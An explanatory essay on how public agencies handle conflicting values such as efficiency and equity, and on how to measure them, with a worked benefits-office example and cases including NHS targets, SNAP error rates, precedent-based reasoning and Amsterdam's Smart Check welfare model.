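In this literature, a firewall is a boundary between departments or officials, each responsible for a different value. Many Western governments, for example, have an environment department, while the departments responsible for production keep their existing policies. Every value then has a committed defender, and officials know what their job is. But departments learn little from each other, and the conflict returns when two of them deal with the same case.

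De Graaf notes that firewalls work best when clearly defined jobs are done by stable professions. They work badly when the values are too closely connected. For example, the public wants police officers to think about liberty while controlling crime, so a separate liberty department would not be enough.

A firewall becomes a set of separate machine checks, each with its own owner. Suppose the benefits office's fraud team owns a check that requires a yearly saving of at least 700,000 euros, and its equal-treatment officer owns one that requires a gap between groups of no more than 1 point. Setting A saves enough but has a gap of 3 points. Settings B and D have small enough gaps but save only 600,000 and 300,000 euros. No setting passes both checks, and neither owner has any reason to relax their check.

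*Competing Public Values* (Steenhuisen, 2009) describes a similar risk in the oversight of utilities such as electricity and rail. Price regulators, safety inspectors and other bodies each pursue their own objective and may work against each other. When results disappoint, they tend to add more checks, which can start a vicious circle regardless of how well the companies perform. An agency with a dozen value-conformance checks could have the same problem if the owner of each check reacted to bad news by tightening it.

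Escalation is one way out of the deadlock. A child-protection worker who cannot reconcile a family's privacy with a child's safety may take the case to a manager. The manager has the authority to decide but probably knows the family less well, and the child has to wait. In software, the equivalent rule sends the problem to a person. If the two checks disagree, the office keeps its current setting and sends both results to the director, who still needs some basis for choosing.

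### Changing priorities over time

Thacher and Rein call emphasising one value until resistance builds, and then turning to another, "cycling". Police forces do this when they concentrate on controlling crime, find that relations with the community have suffered, and change course. De Graaf sees a similar pattern in social security. An efficient benefits system overlooks people's circumstances, public anger leads to more individual attention, and the system becomes so expensive that the government makes it efficient again.

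Cycling between values prevents the paralysis that can come from pursuing them all at once. An agency that keeps what it learned in each phase may get better at serving both values, which researchers call spiralling. But it may get worse at serving one while it concentrates on the other, and each switch costs money.

An office could program its software to change priorities on set dates. For example, the benefits office could run A from January to June and D from July to December. If applications and flags came in evenly and the same group did worse throughout, the office would save 600,000 euros over the year, with a gap of 1.7 points, 80 per cent of decisions explained and 70 per cent of flags reviewed. B saves the same amount and does better on the other three measures, so alternating between A and D would make sense only if the office learned something from it that it could not learn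 by running B.

Changing the setting on a fixed date is also a crude substitute for responding to resistance. The software would make the change on 1 July whether or not anyone had complained, and it would treat identical files differently in June and July. The office could instead have the software trigger a review of priorities whenever the number of successful appeals passed a set threshold.

Incrementalism increases the emphasis on one value in small steps. Some governments, for example, raise the pension age by a few months at a time. Small steps suit an agency that lacks information about the effects of a large change, and they provoke less opposition. However, officials who dislike the change may carry on as before, because each step is so small.

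As a machine-checkable rule, this could be a limit that tightens every year. The office might allow a gap of 3 points this year, 2 points next year and 1 point the year after, which would let it run A for one year only. Putting the schedule in software makes it harder to stall unnoticed, because somebody would have to change the rule. But the delay would still hurt the applicants in the first year.

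### Leaving the values unranked

In hybridization, policies based on different values exist side by side, often because a new government adds its own policies to those it inherits. Stewart's example is new public management, a reform movement that brought business methods into government. It added market values to the traditional ethos of public service, so public servants had to be efficient and responsive as well as professional and neutral.

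This approach keeps all the values in official language, and the tension between them can lead officials to new solutions. But officials get little guidance on what to do when the values conflict. Competing aims can also hide poor performance, because an agency can usually point to one it achieved.

De Graaf describes a related strategy in which politicians deliberately write vague policy and leave the dilemma to whoever carries it out. He thinks this is becoming more common in coalition governments, where parties need an agreement on paper.

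Neither strategy gives a machine a complete rule. Software can report savings and gaps side by side, but it can't choose between B and D until someone supplies a ranking, a weight or a floor.

### Choosing between A, B and D

To use a weighted sum, the benefits office first has to put euros and percentages on a common scale from 0 to 1. It can divide each saving by A's saving of 900,000 euros. For equity, it can divide each gap by A's gap of 3 points and subtract the result from 1, so that a setting with no gap scores 1. It can write the other two percentages as decimals.

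| Setting | Efficiency (saving) | Equity (gap) | Transparency (decisions explained) | Accountability (flags reviewed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.333 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With equal weights, B's total is 0.25 × (0.667 + 0.667 + 0.900 + 1.000) = 0.808. The next table compares this rule with four others.

| Rule | A | B | D | Choice |
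|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.808 | 0.800 | B |
| 0.4 on equity, 0.2 on each of the others | 0.400 | 0.780 | 0.813 | D |
| 0.7 on efficiency, 0.1 on each of the others | 0.800 | 0.723 | 0.520 | A |
| Floors (gap of at most 1.0 point, 90% explained, 100% reviewed), then the largest saving | Fails | Passes, saves 600,000 euros | Passes, saves 300,000 euros | B |
| Equity in strict first place | Gap of 3.0 | Gap of 1.0 | Gap of 0.4 | D |

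Each setting wins under at least one rule, so whoever chooses the rule has largely chosen the setting.

Even equal weights imply prices. A third of the efficiency scale is 300,000 euros and a third of the equity scale is 1 point, so equal weights value a 1-point reduction in the gap at 300,000 euros a year. They value explaining another 10 per cent of decisions at 90,000 euros. At these prices, D's smaller gap is worth 180,000 euros and its extra explanations are worth 90,000. The total is 30,000 euros less than the extra saving from B.

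With a weight of 0.4 on equity and 0.2 on each of the others, a point of equity is worth 600,000 euros and D wins comfortably. With 0.7 on efficiency and 0.1 on each of the others, it is worth about 43,000 euros. The office should probably show people these prices when it consults them, because they can judge more easily whether a point is worth 300,000 euros than whether equity deserves a weight of 0.25.

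B's narrow win is also fragile. If the office raised the weight on equity from 0.25 to above 0.28 and kept the other three weights equal, D would win. The choice of scale can also change the winner, even when the weights stay the same. If an engineer divided the savings by 1.2 million euros, the office's estimate of its yearly losses to errors, instead of by 900,000, B would score 0.767 and D 0.779 with equal weights. The office's record of its choices should therefore include the scales.

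A weighted sum lets enough of one value make up for any shortfall in another, so A can win even though 60 per cent of its flags have no named reviewer. Floors prevent this, but using them assumes that someone can justify the exact level. B only just meets two of the floors in the table. If the office allowed a gap of 0.9 points instead of 1.0, it would have to choose D and give up 300,000 euros a year. D also gets no credit for its smaller gap under this method, because B's gap is small enough to pass.

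Under a strict order, no saving can justify even the slightest loss on the first-ranked value. If equity comes first, a setting with a gap of 0.3 points would beat D even if it saved nothing. Such small differences may be due to chance. If 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to the smaller group and the tool wrongly flags about 3 per cent of everyone, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about 0.4 points. The office could treat gaps within 1 point of the smallest as ties. B and D would then tie on equity, and B would win on savings. Lower-ranked values can also decide the result. If accountability comes first, B and D tie at 100 per cent, so B wins if efficiency is second and D wins if equity is second.

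The benefits office could probably best defend combining two of these rules. It could set floors for whatever the law or basic fairness requires, such as a named reviewer for every flag, which rules out A. It could then ask openly whether D's smaller gap and extra explanations are worth 300,000 euros a year. The office would still have to choose between B and D, but it wouldn't have to put a price on the reviewers.

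Some applicants will lose out under any setting, and the office could compensate them. De Graaf mentions residents near Schiphol airport who received home insulation when the airport expanded. Compensation can be expensive to administer. For every euro paid for earthquake damage from gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen, another 74 cents went on bureaucracy. The benefits office might keep this cost down if its software triggered a fixed payment whenever a wrong flag delayed a benefit by more than two weeks. But a later payment may not help someone who has already lost their home.

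### Using past decisions as a rule

After the office chooses a setting, a caseworker still has to decide what to do about each flag. The remaining strategy, casuistry, suits these decisions because the caseworker compares each case with similar ones instead of applying a general ranking. Police officers reason this way when they judge how much force a situation justifies.

Casuistry lets one person consider all the values and give each case its own solution, and officials learn from comparing cases. But it takes time and puts pressure on whoever decides. De Graaf adds that the relevant knowledge is often scattered among many staff who act separately, so two caseworkers may resolve the same conflict in opposite ways without knowing it.

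Courts try to prevent this by following precedent. Spicer (2009), in *Value Conflict and Legal Reasoning in Public Administration*, argues that legal reasoning can help administrators with conflicts between values. The philosopher John Horty has made the method precise enough for a computer. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), he argues that courts build up a shared order of priority among reasons, one case at a time, more than they create and modify rules. Each decision establishes that the reason given for it outweighs the reasons on the other side. Later courts may decide freely as long as they do not contradict the priorities already in place.

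Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office must decide whether to pay a flagged applicant now or wait for more documents. The office has decided two cases and is considering a third.

| Case | Reasons to pay now | Reasons to hold | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk of eviction; clean record | Missing payslip | Pay | Risk of eviction |
| 2 | Risk of eviction | Missing payslip; earnings contradict tax data | Hold | Earnings contradict tax data |
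| 3 | Risk of eviction | Missing payslip | Open | – |

Case 1 establishes that a risk of eviction outweighs a missing payslip. Case 2 is consistent with this, although that applicant also faced eviction and had to wait, because the caseworker relied on the contradiction with the tax data, which was absent from Case 1. Under Case 1, the second caseworker was therefore free to pay or hold. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent.

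In Case 3, the office must pay. To hold the payment, the caseworker would have to say that a missing payslip outweighs a risk of eviction, which is the opposite of what Case 1 established.

Software can test this by comparing decisions in pairs. Let R be the reason given for an old decision and L the set of reasons it overrode, and let R′ and L′ be the same for a new decision with the opposite outcome. The two conflict exactly when R is contained in L′ and R′ is contained in L, meaning that each decision overrode the reason given for the other. Holding the payment in Case 3 would conflict with Case 1 in this way, so it would fail the check.

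A simpler model ignores the reasons that officials give. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes this model as a fortiori reasoning, in which an earlier case settles a new one only if the new one is at least as strong for the same outcome. Case 3 is a weaker case for paying than Case 1 because the applicant has no clean record, so under this model the caseworker could hold the payment. The office therefore gets a stricter check if its caseworkers record the deciding reason as well as the outcome.

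Real collections of cases may already contain contradictions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which the plaintiff wins a weaker case and loses a stronger one, so the two precedents require opposite outcomes in a third case. The paper resolves such conflicts using the date of each decision and the seniority of the court. The benefits office could rank an appeal tribunal's decisions above its caseworkers' decisions, and newer decisions above older ones from the same level.

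*Towards a generalized Reason model* (Thoelke, 2024) suggests Horty's model as a possible middle way between writing norms for AI systems by hand and having the systems learn them from data. Each of those approaches lacks a desirable property, such as transparency or the ability to cover many situations. An office can add to a base of decided cases as it gains experience, and a person can still trace each result to a particular decision.

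The model can show that decisions are consistent, but not that they are good. If Case 1 had gone the other way, the same check would have required the office to hold the payment in Case 3. Someone must also decide whether an applicant's letter about rent arrears counts as a "risk of eviction", and two caseworkers could describe the same file differently and both pass the check.

An office might try to avoid this work by giving a language model the written policy and some similar past cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such cases on 65 borderline requests, which the researchers wrote under nine paraphrased public policies, mostly about refunds, warranties and claims. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each request with three near-copies of it as past cases. Changing the recorded outcomes of the three cases from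 "deny" to "approve", with the facts left the same, raised the approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without a warning and 21.8 points when the researchers told the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decided.

Larger models were less likely to copy past outcomes, and Yao and colleagues found no tendency to follow them in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. But the facts of the past cases still affected both models, in an unexpected direction. When the researchers removed the recorded outcomes, all six Claude and GPT models had approval rates 13 to 41 points lower alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial, probably because they judged each request by contrast with the other cases. In one example, DeepSeek treated hot water running out after ten minutes in a holiday flat as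 a minor inconvenience when the other cases involved flats with no hot water or a cancelled stay.

This would be a serious problem for the benefits office, where an applicant two weeks behind on rent might look comfortable next to three people about to lose their homes. Horty's model avoids the problem because it compares only the listed reasons, so a dramatic precedent has no more effect than an ordinary one with the same reasons.

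### Whether the strategies are rational

One objection to the coping strategies is that they describe what officials do without showing that officials should do it. Thacher and Rein derived their strategies from practice, and Stewart attributes much of government activity to the need to choose between values without causing disruption. An official could use these terms to excuse almost anything. Neglecting a value for five years could count as cycling, and making a powerless department responsible for an inconvenient value could count as a firewall.

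*The Values of the Management of Value Conflict* (2024) identifies a contradiction in how scholars present the strategies. Scholars describe these strategies as practical reasoning in search of the common interest, but also as tools for getting past obstacles to particular interests.

Thacher and Rein argue that each of their strategies can be rational in some institutional contexts. In their view, a rational choice doesn't always require a common scale, since people can also judge what is appropriate in a particular time and place. This is a good reply to the view that only a weighted sum is rational, but it doesn't show that a particular use of a strategy is rational. *The Values of the Management of Value Conflict* tries to fill this gap by using the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's analysis of compromise to separate more justifiable strategies from less justifiable ones.

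Rutgers (2019), in *The Rationalities of Public Values*, considers incommensurability important for the foundations of public values but hardly relevant to conflicts in practice, where officials have to decide anyway. De Graaf (2015), in *The Bright Future of Value Pluralism in Public Administration*, answers similar doubts about its relevance by pointing to the many conflicts between values that matter in themselves. Incommensurability does at least affect which rule the benefits office can honestly use, because a weighted sum requires a common scale for all the values and a floor does not.

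The office could test its use of a strategy by explaining it to the people it disadvantages. Someone whose application was flagged in May is unlikely to accept the explanation that savings had priority until the end of June. The applicant in Case 2 might accept that the office holds payments when earnings contradict the tax data, especially if a caseworker could show that the office had treated others the same way.

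## Turning a value into something that can be measured

The benefits office could compare settings A, B and D only because someone had already chosen a measure for each of four values. Transparency, for example, was measured by the column "Decisions explained". A different measure might have changed which setting came out best, so the office needs a reason for each one. Published guidelines are little help. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, found that guidelines too often describe values vaguely. Developers then have to interpret the values themselves, and they may do so inconsistently.

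### Values, norms and design requirements

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed the values hierarchy to help engineers interpret values. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) describes its three levels, from top to bottom: values, norms that define what respecting a value means in a particular setting, and design requirements specific enough to build.

His standard example is housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that each hen should have enough living space, and the requirement is a floor area. Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report of one of his lectures, gives the area as at least 450 square centimetres per hen. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, a report of a lecture two years later, gives 1,100. Both figures fit the same norm, so whoever picks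 the figure decides a good deal about animal welfare.

Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for. A compulsory field for the reviewer's name in the benefits office's database, for example, is there for accountability. If nobody can say what a field is for, the office can probably delete it.

Van de Poel distinguishes conceptualising a value, or saying what it is, from specifying it, or working out what it requires in a given setting. Privacy can mean that information stays secret, that people control who receives it, or that it circulates only where people would find that appropriate. A health app built for secrecy would collect as little data as possible, while one built for control would need a screen where users choose what to share and a record of their choices. The Delft report argues that the hierarchy should have a fourth level for conceptualisation,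 because the three-level diagram doesn't show it. This seems right, because people who agree on the word "privacy" can mean different things by it and so want different software.

The hierarchy also starts from the assumption that the thing should be designed. Someone at the Delft lecture asked whether a person who cares about hens should be designing battery cages, and van de Poel acknowledged that his approach does not cover that question. The benefits office could likewise derive careful requirements for its flagging tool without asking whether to flag people at all.

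### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

The second method grades a system that already exists. VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, published it as the specification VDE SPEC 90012. The grades run from A to G, and VDE (2022) says it used the energy labels on household appliances as its model.

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out the four levels of VCIO: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A criterion defines what counts as fulfilling the value. An indicator is a sign that the criterion is met, usually phrased as a question, and the observables are the possible answers, each with a grade. One indicator for accountability is whether people have a channel for giving feedback and getting information about the system.

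| Grade | What an assessor would observe |
|---|---|
| A | A body that can answer people individually and can also enforce a review of the system |
| B | A body that can answer people individually |
| C | A channel that gives only standard information |
| G | No channel |

Hauschke and Hildebrandt stress that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. People have to make a new value judgement at each step, such as deciding here that the power to enforce a review is worth one grade.

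The assessor combines grades by averaging them, counting A as 0 and G as 6, and rounding to the nearest whole number. Some indicators are "anchors", and a G on a negative anchor gives the whole criterion a G. But there are no anchors when the assessor averages the criteria into a grade for the value. Transparency has four criteria: documentation of the data, documentation of the system, intelligibility and access. A system with a G on intelligibility and an A on the other three averages 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, a C. An agency could therefore display a respectable transparency grade for a system that nobody can understand. The benefits office would do better to publish the four grades separately.

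The specification covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. It leaves out efficiency, so the office has to work out its own indicator for that value.

### Three indicators for the benefits office

The table turns three of the office's values into one indicator each, with invented results. Equity needs a separate discussion because its measures can contradict one another.

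| Value | Norm | Indicator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The office spends no more than it needs to decide each application | Running cost divided by the number of cases | 120 euros |
| Transparency | Anyone can find out how the tool works | Share of ten listed items, such as the data it uses and its error rates, that the office has published | 90% |
| Accountability | An official answers for every flag | Share of flags whose log entry has a name, a time, a reason and an outcome | 100% |

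**Cost per case** leaves out work that the office shifts to applicants. Suppose caseworkers stop requesting payslips from employers and tell applicants to upload them instead. The office saves 150,000 euros a year, and its cost per case falls from 120 to 105 euros. If this takes each of the 10,000 applicants an extra hour and a half, and their time is worth 12 euros an hour, they lose time worth 180,000 euros. The indicator improves even though the public is 30,000 euros worse off.

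The indicator also counts a wrong decision the same as a right one. If the office counts each appeal as a new case, mistakes that lead to appeals increase the number of cases it divides by. The office could improve the measure by counting only decisions that are upheld on review, and by asking a sample of applicants how long the process took.

Publishing information doesn't show that anyone understands it. The office could put all ten items online in a 60-page document that no applicant opens. VDE's specification goes further by including a question about whether the developer tested its explanations with the people affected, but the answer shows only that a test took place. A more direct check would be to ask flagged applicants what was wrong with their application and what they could do about it.

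If 130 of 200 applicants answered correctly, the result would be 65 per cent, with a margin of error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to show that a 90 per cent publication score is a poor guide to understanding, but not to detect a 3-point improvement. The 65 per cent may also be too high, because people who were confused by the letter are probably less likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

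A complete log shows that someone could be held to account, but not that anyone was. Rystrøm and colleagues describe accountability for AI in government as the requirement that public action be attributable to an actor who can be held answerable for it. A log largely meets that requirement. Under Bovens's definition, however, the official must also explain the decision to a forum, such as an auditor. For example, an official may be named on 400 flags from one afternoon without ever having had to explain any of them.

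The office could also measure the share of complaints that received a reply from someone with the power to change the decision. It should be careful about counting sanctions, because a year without any may mean either that officials did nothing wrong or that nobody checked.

### Scoring a rule by simulation

These indicators describe what has already happened. Before adopting a rule, an agency may want to estimate how much the rule would serve a value. Computer scientists often use functions to determine whether a norm promotes a value, but *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* says they typically overlook the mathematics behind these functions. It singles out the work of Carles Sierra, Nardine Osman and colleagues as an exception.

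Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, treat the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to the next. A norm changes where the actions lead. For example, receiving a salary of 1,000 euros leaves someone 1,000 euros richer in a world without taxes and 800 euros richer under a 20 per cent income tax. A value is a preference between states, on a scale from −1 (much worse) to 1 (much better). The alignment of a norm with a value is then the average change per step, over every sequence of events that can happen under the norm:

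Algn(n, v) = Σₚ Σ_d Prfᵥ(p, d) ÷ Σₚ length(p)

Here n is the norm, v is the value, p is one sequence of events and d is a step in it. Prfᵥ(p, d) is how much better or worse the world is after step d than before it, judged by v. The number of possible sequences is usually enormous, so Sierra and colleagues suggest simulating a random sample of fixed-length sequences.

Suppose the benefits office simulates a rule that holds every flagged payment, and judges it by the size of the backlog. The weekly changes are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2 in one three-week sequence, and −0.3, 0 and +0.3 in another. The total is 0.3 over six steps, so the alignment is 0.05, a slight improvement. The second sequence adds nothing to the total, although the backlog grew badly in its first week and some applicants may have missed their rent. Sierra and colleagues note that one might prefer a steady rise to a fluctuating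 one, and that a fuller formula could account for this.

They also acknowledge that the formula gives likely and unlikely events the same weight, and that the preferences belong to a particular person. When an analyst combines several people's preferences across several values, the result can depend on whether the analyst combines the people or the values first, although simple averages avoid this. They accept in a footnote that their approach eventually commits them to treating values as commensurable. An agency that regards its values as incommensurable can still use the formula for one value at a time.

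Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, tested a version of the method that scores only the final state of each sequence, using an imaginary society of 200 people. Scoring only the final state often makes little difference, because if each step's change is the difference between two scores, the scores in between cancel out, leaving only the first and last.

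Everyone in the simulation starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100, and the computer sorts them into five equal groups from poorest to richest. At each step, people pay a share of their wealth as tax into a common fund. Ten people always try to evade the tax, and those who get caught pay it plus a fine. The fund grows by 5 per cent and goes back to the groups in fixed proportions. The norms are the tax rates, the proportions returned to each group, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50 per cent) and the size of the fine.

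Montes and Sierra measured two values:

- Equality is 1 − 2 × the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything).
- Fairness is 2 × the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group − 1.

Both scores run from −1 to 1. A search program then looked for the norms with the best average score over 500 simulated sequences of ten steps each.

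| What the norms were tuned for | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no taxes) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Equality × fairness | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Tuning for equality almost eliminated wealth differences, but only 36 per cent of evaders ended up in the poorest group. In the sequence that Montes and Sierra plotted, most evaders became the richest people in the society. Tuning for fairness put about 96 per cent of evaders in the poorest group but achieved less equality. The last two rows show compromises, in which multiplying the scores favoured fairness and maximising the lower score treated the two values alike. Neither compromise is better on both values, so someone would still have to choose between them.

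Montes and Sierra also worked out how much each norm contributed, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. The best norms for equality beat having no taxes by 0.61 points, and taxes accounted for 0.50 of those points. The chance of getting caught, the fine and the way the fund was shared out each contributed 0.42 to 0.46 points to fairness. An agency could use this method to find out which rules it can drop without losing much.

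The measure of fairness is the weakest part of the exercise. Each group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so the poorest group always includes at least 30 honest people, whom the measure does not count. The norms tuned for fairness gave that group only 2 per cent of the fund, which kept its honest members poor as well as its evaders, and Montes and Sierra note that many law-abiding people became poorer. A benefits office that measured fairness by how many cheats it had stopped could likewise make honest applicants poorer and still score very well.

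### When a measure becomes a target

Unlike the people in the simulation, real officials change their behaviour in response to the norms, especially when their jobs depend on a number. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated a law about this in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes a version in which a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people rely on a social statistic for decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

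An indicator is only a sign of the value. A letter on file is a fairly good sign that an applicant knows why the tool flagged the application, as long as caseworkers write letters to explain the flag. If they start writing letters just to have them on file, a letter becomes a weaker sign, even though the count of letters is still accurate.

Bevan and Hood describe three forms of gaming that were common under Soviet production targets. All three could affect the office's target of sending 98 per cent of letters within five working days.

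- **Ratchet effects** arise when this year's result becomes next year's target. A manager who could reach 99.9 per cent has a reason to stop at 98.
- **Threshold effects** arise because only one side of the line counts. A letter that is already six days late can't improve the score, so a caseworker under pressure has no reason to send it before today's letters.
- **Output distortions** arise when staff neglect whatever the target leaves out, such as whether the letters make sense.

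The amount of gaming depends on the staff as well as the target. Some people report their own failures and others simply do their best, but some will manipulate figures given a reason and an opportunity. Bevan and Hood warn that honest staff may start doing the same after seeing that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. A target that works well in its first year can therefore become less reliable later.

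### Waiting times in the English health service

From 2001 to 2005, the government gave every National Health Service trust in England (a body that runs hospitals or other services) between zero and three stars each year, based mainly on a few key targets. Chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared reported performance before and after the ratings began.

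| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients seen within four hours | 23% waited longer (2002) | 5.3% stayed longer (April–June 2004) |
| 75% of life-threatening ambulance calls reached within eight minutes | 1 trust above 75% (year to March 2000) | 14 of 17 trusts above 75% (year to March 2005) |
| Maximum wait for a first planned admission | 67,000 people waiting over 12 months (March 1998) | 24 people (March 2005) |

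Wales had the same ambulance target but no star ratings, and its ambulances reached only about half of these calls in time between 2001 and 2004. This suggests that pressure from the ratings helped cause the improvement in England.

Some of the improvement came from changes that left patients worse off. Another target was for everybody to be able to see a family doctor within two working days. Many practices met it by refusing to book appointments any further ahead, and 30 per cent of patients in a survey said they couldn't book three or more days in advance. In Bristol, an eye service met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 people were estimated to have lost their sight over two years as a result.

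Bevan and Hood point out that when a service reports meeting a target, there are four possibilities. The service may be performing well. It may have met the target but neglected something unmeasured, as in Bristol. It may have met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, as the family doctors did. Or it may have missed the target and hidden this with ambiguous or invented data. The government could not tell from the figures alone which of these had happened.

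Even so, the targets probably improved waiting times on balance. An audit of data from 55 trusts found reporting errors, but not enough to undermine the national trends. LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who later had no doubt that the approach worked in England and that waiting times fell sharply and steadily. Bevan and Hood themselves say that nobody would want to return to the earlier waits.

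### Payment errors in American food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food, is closer to our benefits office. State officials re-examine a sample of cases, and federal officials re-examine some of those. The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits paid. The Department of Agriculture put it at 10.93 per cent for the 2024 fiscal year, made up of 9.26 points of overpayments and 1.67 of underpayments. The rate includes honest mistakes by households and officials, so it is not a measure of fraud, though it is often mistaken for one.

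States used to earn bonuses for low error rates and pay penalties for persistently high ones, and some of them gamed the measure. In 2015, the department's inspector general reported that states had used consultants and review committees to reduce the errors they reported instead of the errors they made. Virginia and Wisconsin later paid about 7 million dollars each to settle federal claims. The department considered the data so unreliable that it published no national rate for 2015 or 2016. The rate rose from 3.66 per cent in 2014 to 6.30 per cent in 2017, after the department had tightened its procedures, and much of that increase probably came from more honest counting.

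The federal government had always paid the full cost of the benefits themselves. As enacted, a law that Congress passed in July 2025 requires states to start paying a share in October 2027, and the share depends on their error rate.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly cost to a state that issues 1 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | Nothing |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | 50 million dollars |
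| 8% to below 10% | 10% | 100 million dollars |
| 10% or more | 15% | 150 million dollars |

In this example, a state that lowers its error rate from 10.0 to 9.9 per cent saves 50 million dollars, while one that goes from 9.9 to 8.1 saves nothing. Because the rate is estimated from a sample, a state can cross a threshold by chance alone. The law also lets states with rates of about 13.3 per cent or more start paying later, so a state just below that level had a reason to make slightly more errors.

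More seriously, the payment error rate leaves out households that the state wrongly turns away, because they receive no payment. The department counts these cases in a separate measure that doesn't affect the state's share. States can therefore lower their rate by asking for more documents or making people reapply more often, which will cause some eligible people to drop out. This happened in the 1990s, when many states required working households to renew their benefits every few months. *Short Recertification Periods in the U.S. Food Stamp Program* (Kabbani and Wilde, 2003) found that the policy reduced both errors and participation.

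An AI tool that looks for likely errors before payment could have the same effect. Suppose 800 of our office's 10,000 applications contain an error, and the tool's flags lead 300 people to give up instead of sending more documents. If half of them had made no error, the share of errors among the remaining applications falls from 8.0 to 6.7 per cent. The office looks more accurate, but 150 people have lost money they were entitled to. An American state with the same drop would also save a twentieth of its benefit costs.

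### Making indicators harder to game

One remedy is to pair each indicator with another that gets worse when somebody games the first. The office could report cost per case next to the hours that applicants spend, and the error rate next to the number of eligible people who give up. Reporting follow-up waits would have exposed the problem in Bristol much sooner. The tax simulation offers some support for pairing, since norms tuned for equality alone scored −0.28 on fairness, whereas norms tuned to raise the lower of the two scores reached 0.74 on both. But pairing only helps with values that somebody has thought to measure. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Holmstrom and Milgrom in which, if important parts of the work go unmeasured, neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion.

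Another option is to have someone independent check the data. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those firms tended to report readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Benefits offices differ from factories, but an office that grades its own letters has a similar conflict of interest.

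These checks can be small. If a tenth of the office's letters say only that "irregularities" have come to light, an outsider who reads 30 letters at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). In England, inspectors' visits uncovered gaming that the statistics had not revealed, and Bevan and Hood criticised the government for moving towards checking data with more data.

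They also recommend making the assessment less predictable. The office might choose which questions to ask applicants only after it has sent the letters, so that caseworkers can't tailor the letters to the questions. This would plausibly help, and random re-measurement was part of what worked in Gujarat, but the experiment did not test unpredictability on its own. It is also less fair to staff, who may reasonably want to know in advance what counts as good work.

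The office could also attach weaker consequences to some of its indicators. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between "dials", which measure something well enough to act on, and "tin openers", which only show where to start asking questions. Days until payment is close to a dial, while the share of applicants who understood their letter is a tin opener. Judging by the Welsh ambulances, removing all the pressure would be a mistake, so the office could still hold its managers to the days until payment. If the score for understanding was low, it could send someone to read the letters and talk to the people who received them.

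## Choosing between incompatible measures of equal treatment

When the benefits office compared its settings, it measured equity by the gap in false positive share between groups. Other measures are just as reasonable, and some would lead to a different conclusion about the same tool. Amsterdam faced this problem with Smart Check, an AI model for screening welfare applications. The city gave journalists its code and ran the journalists' tests on real cases, so the numbers behind its choice are public.

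### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

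The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets a person see how much each characteristic added to a score. It used 15 characteristics, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

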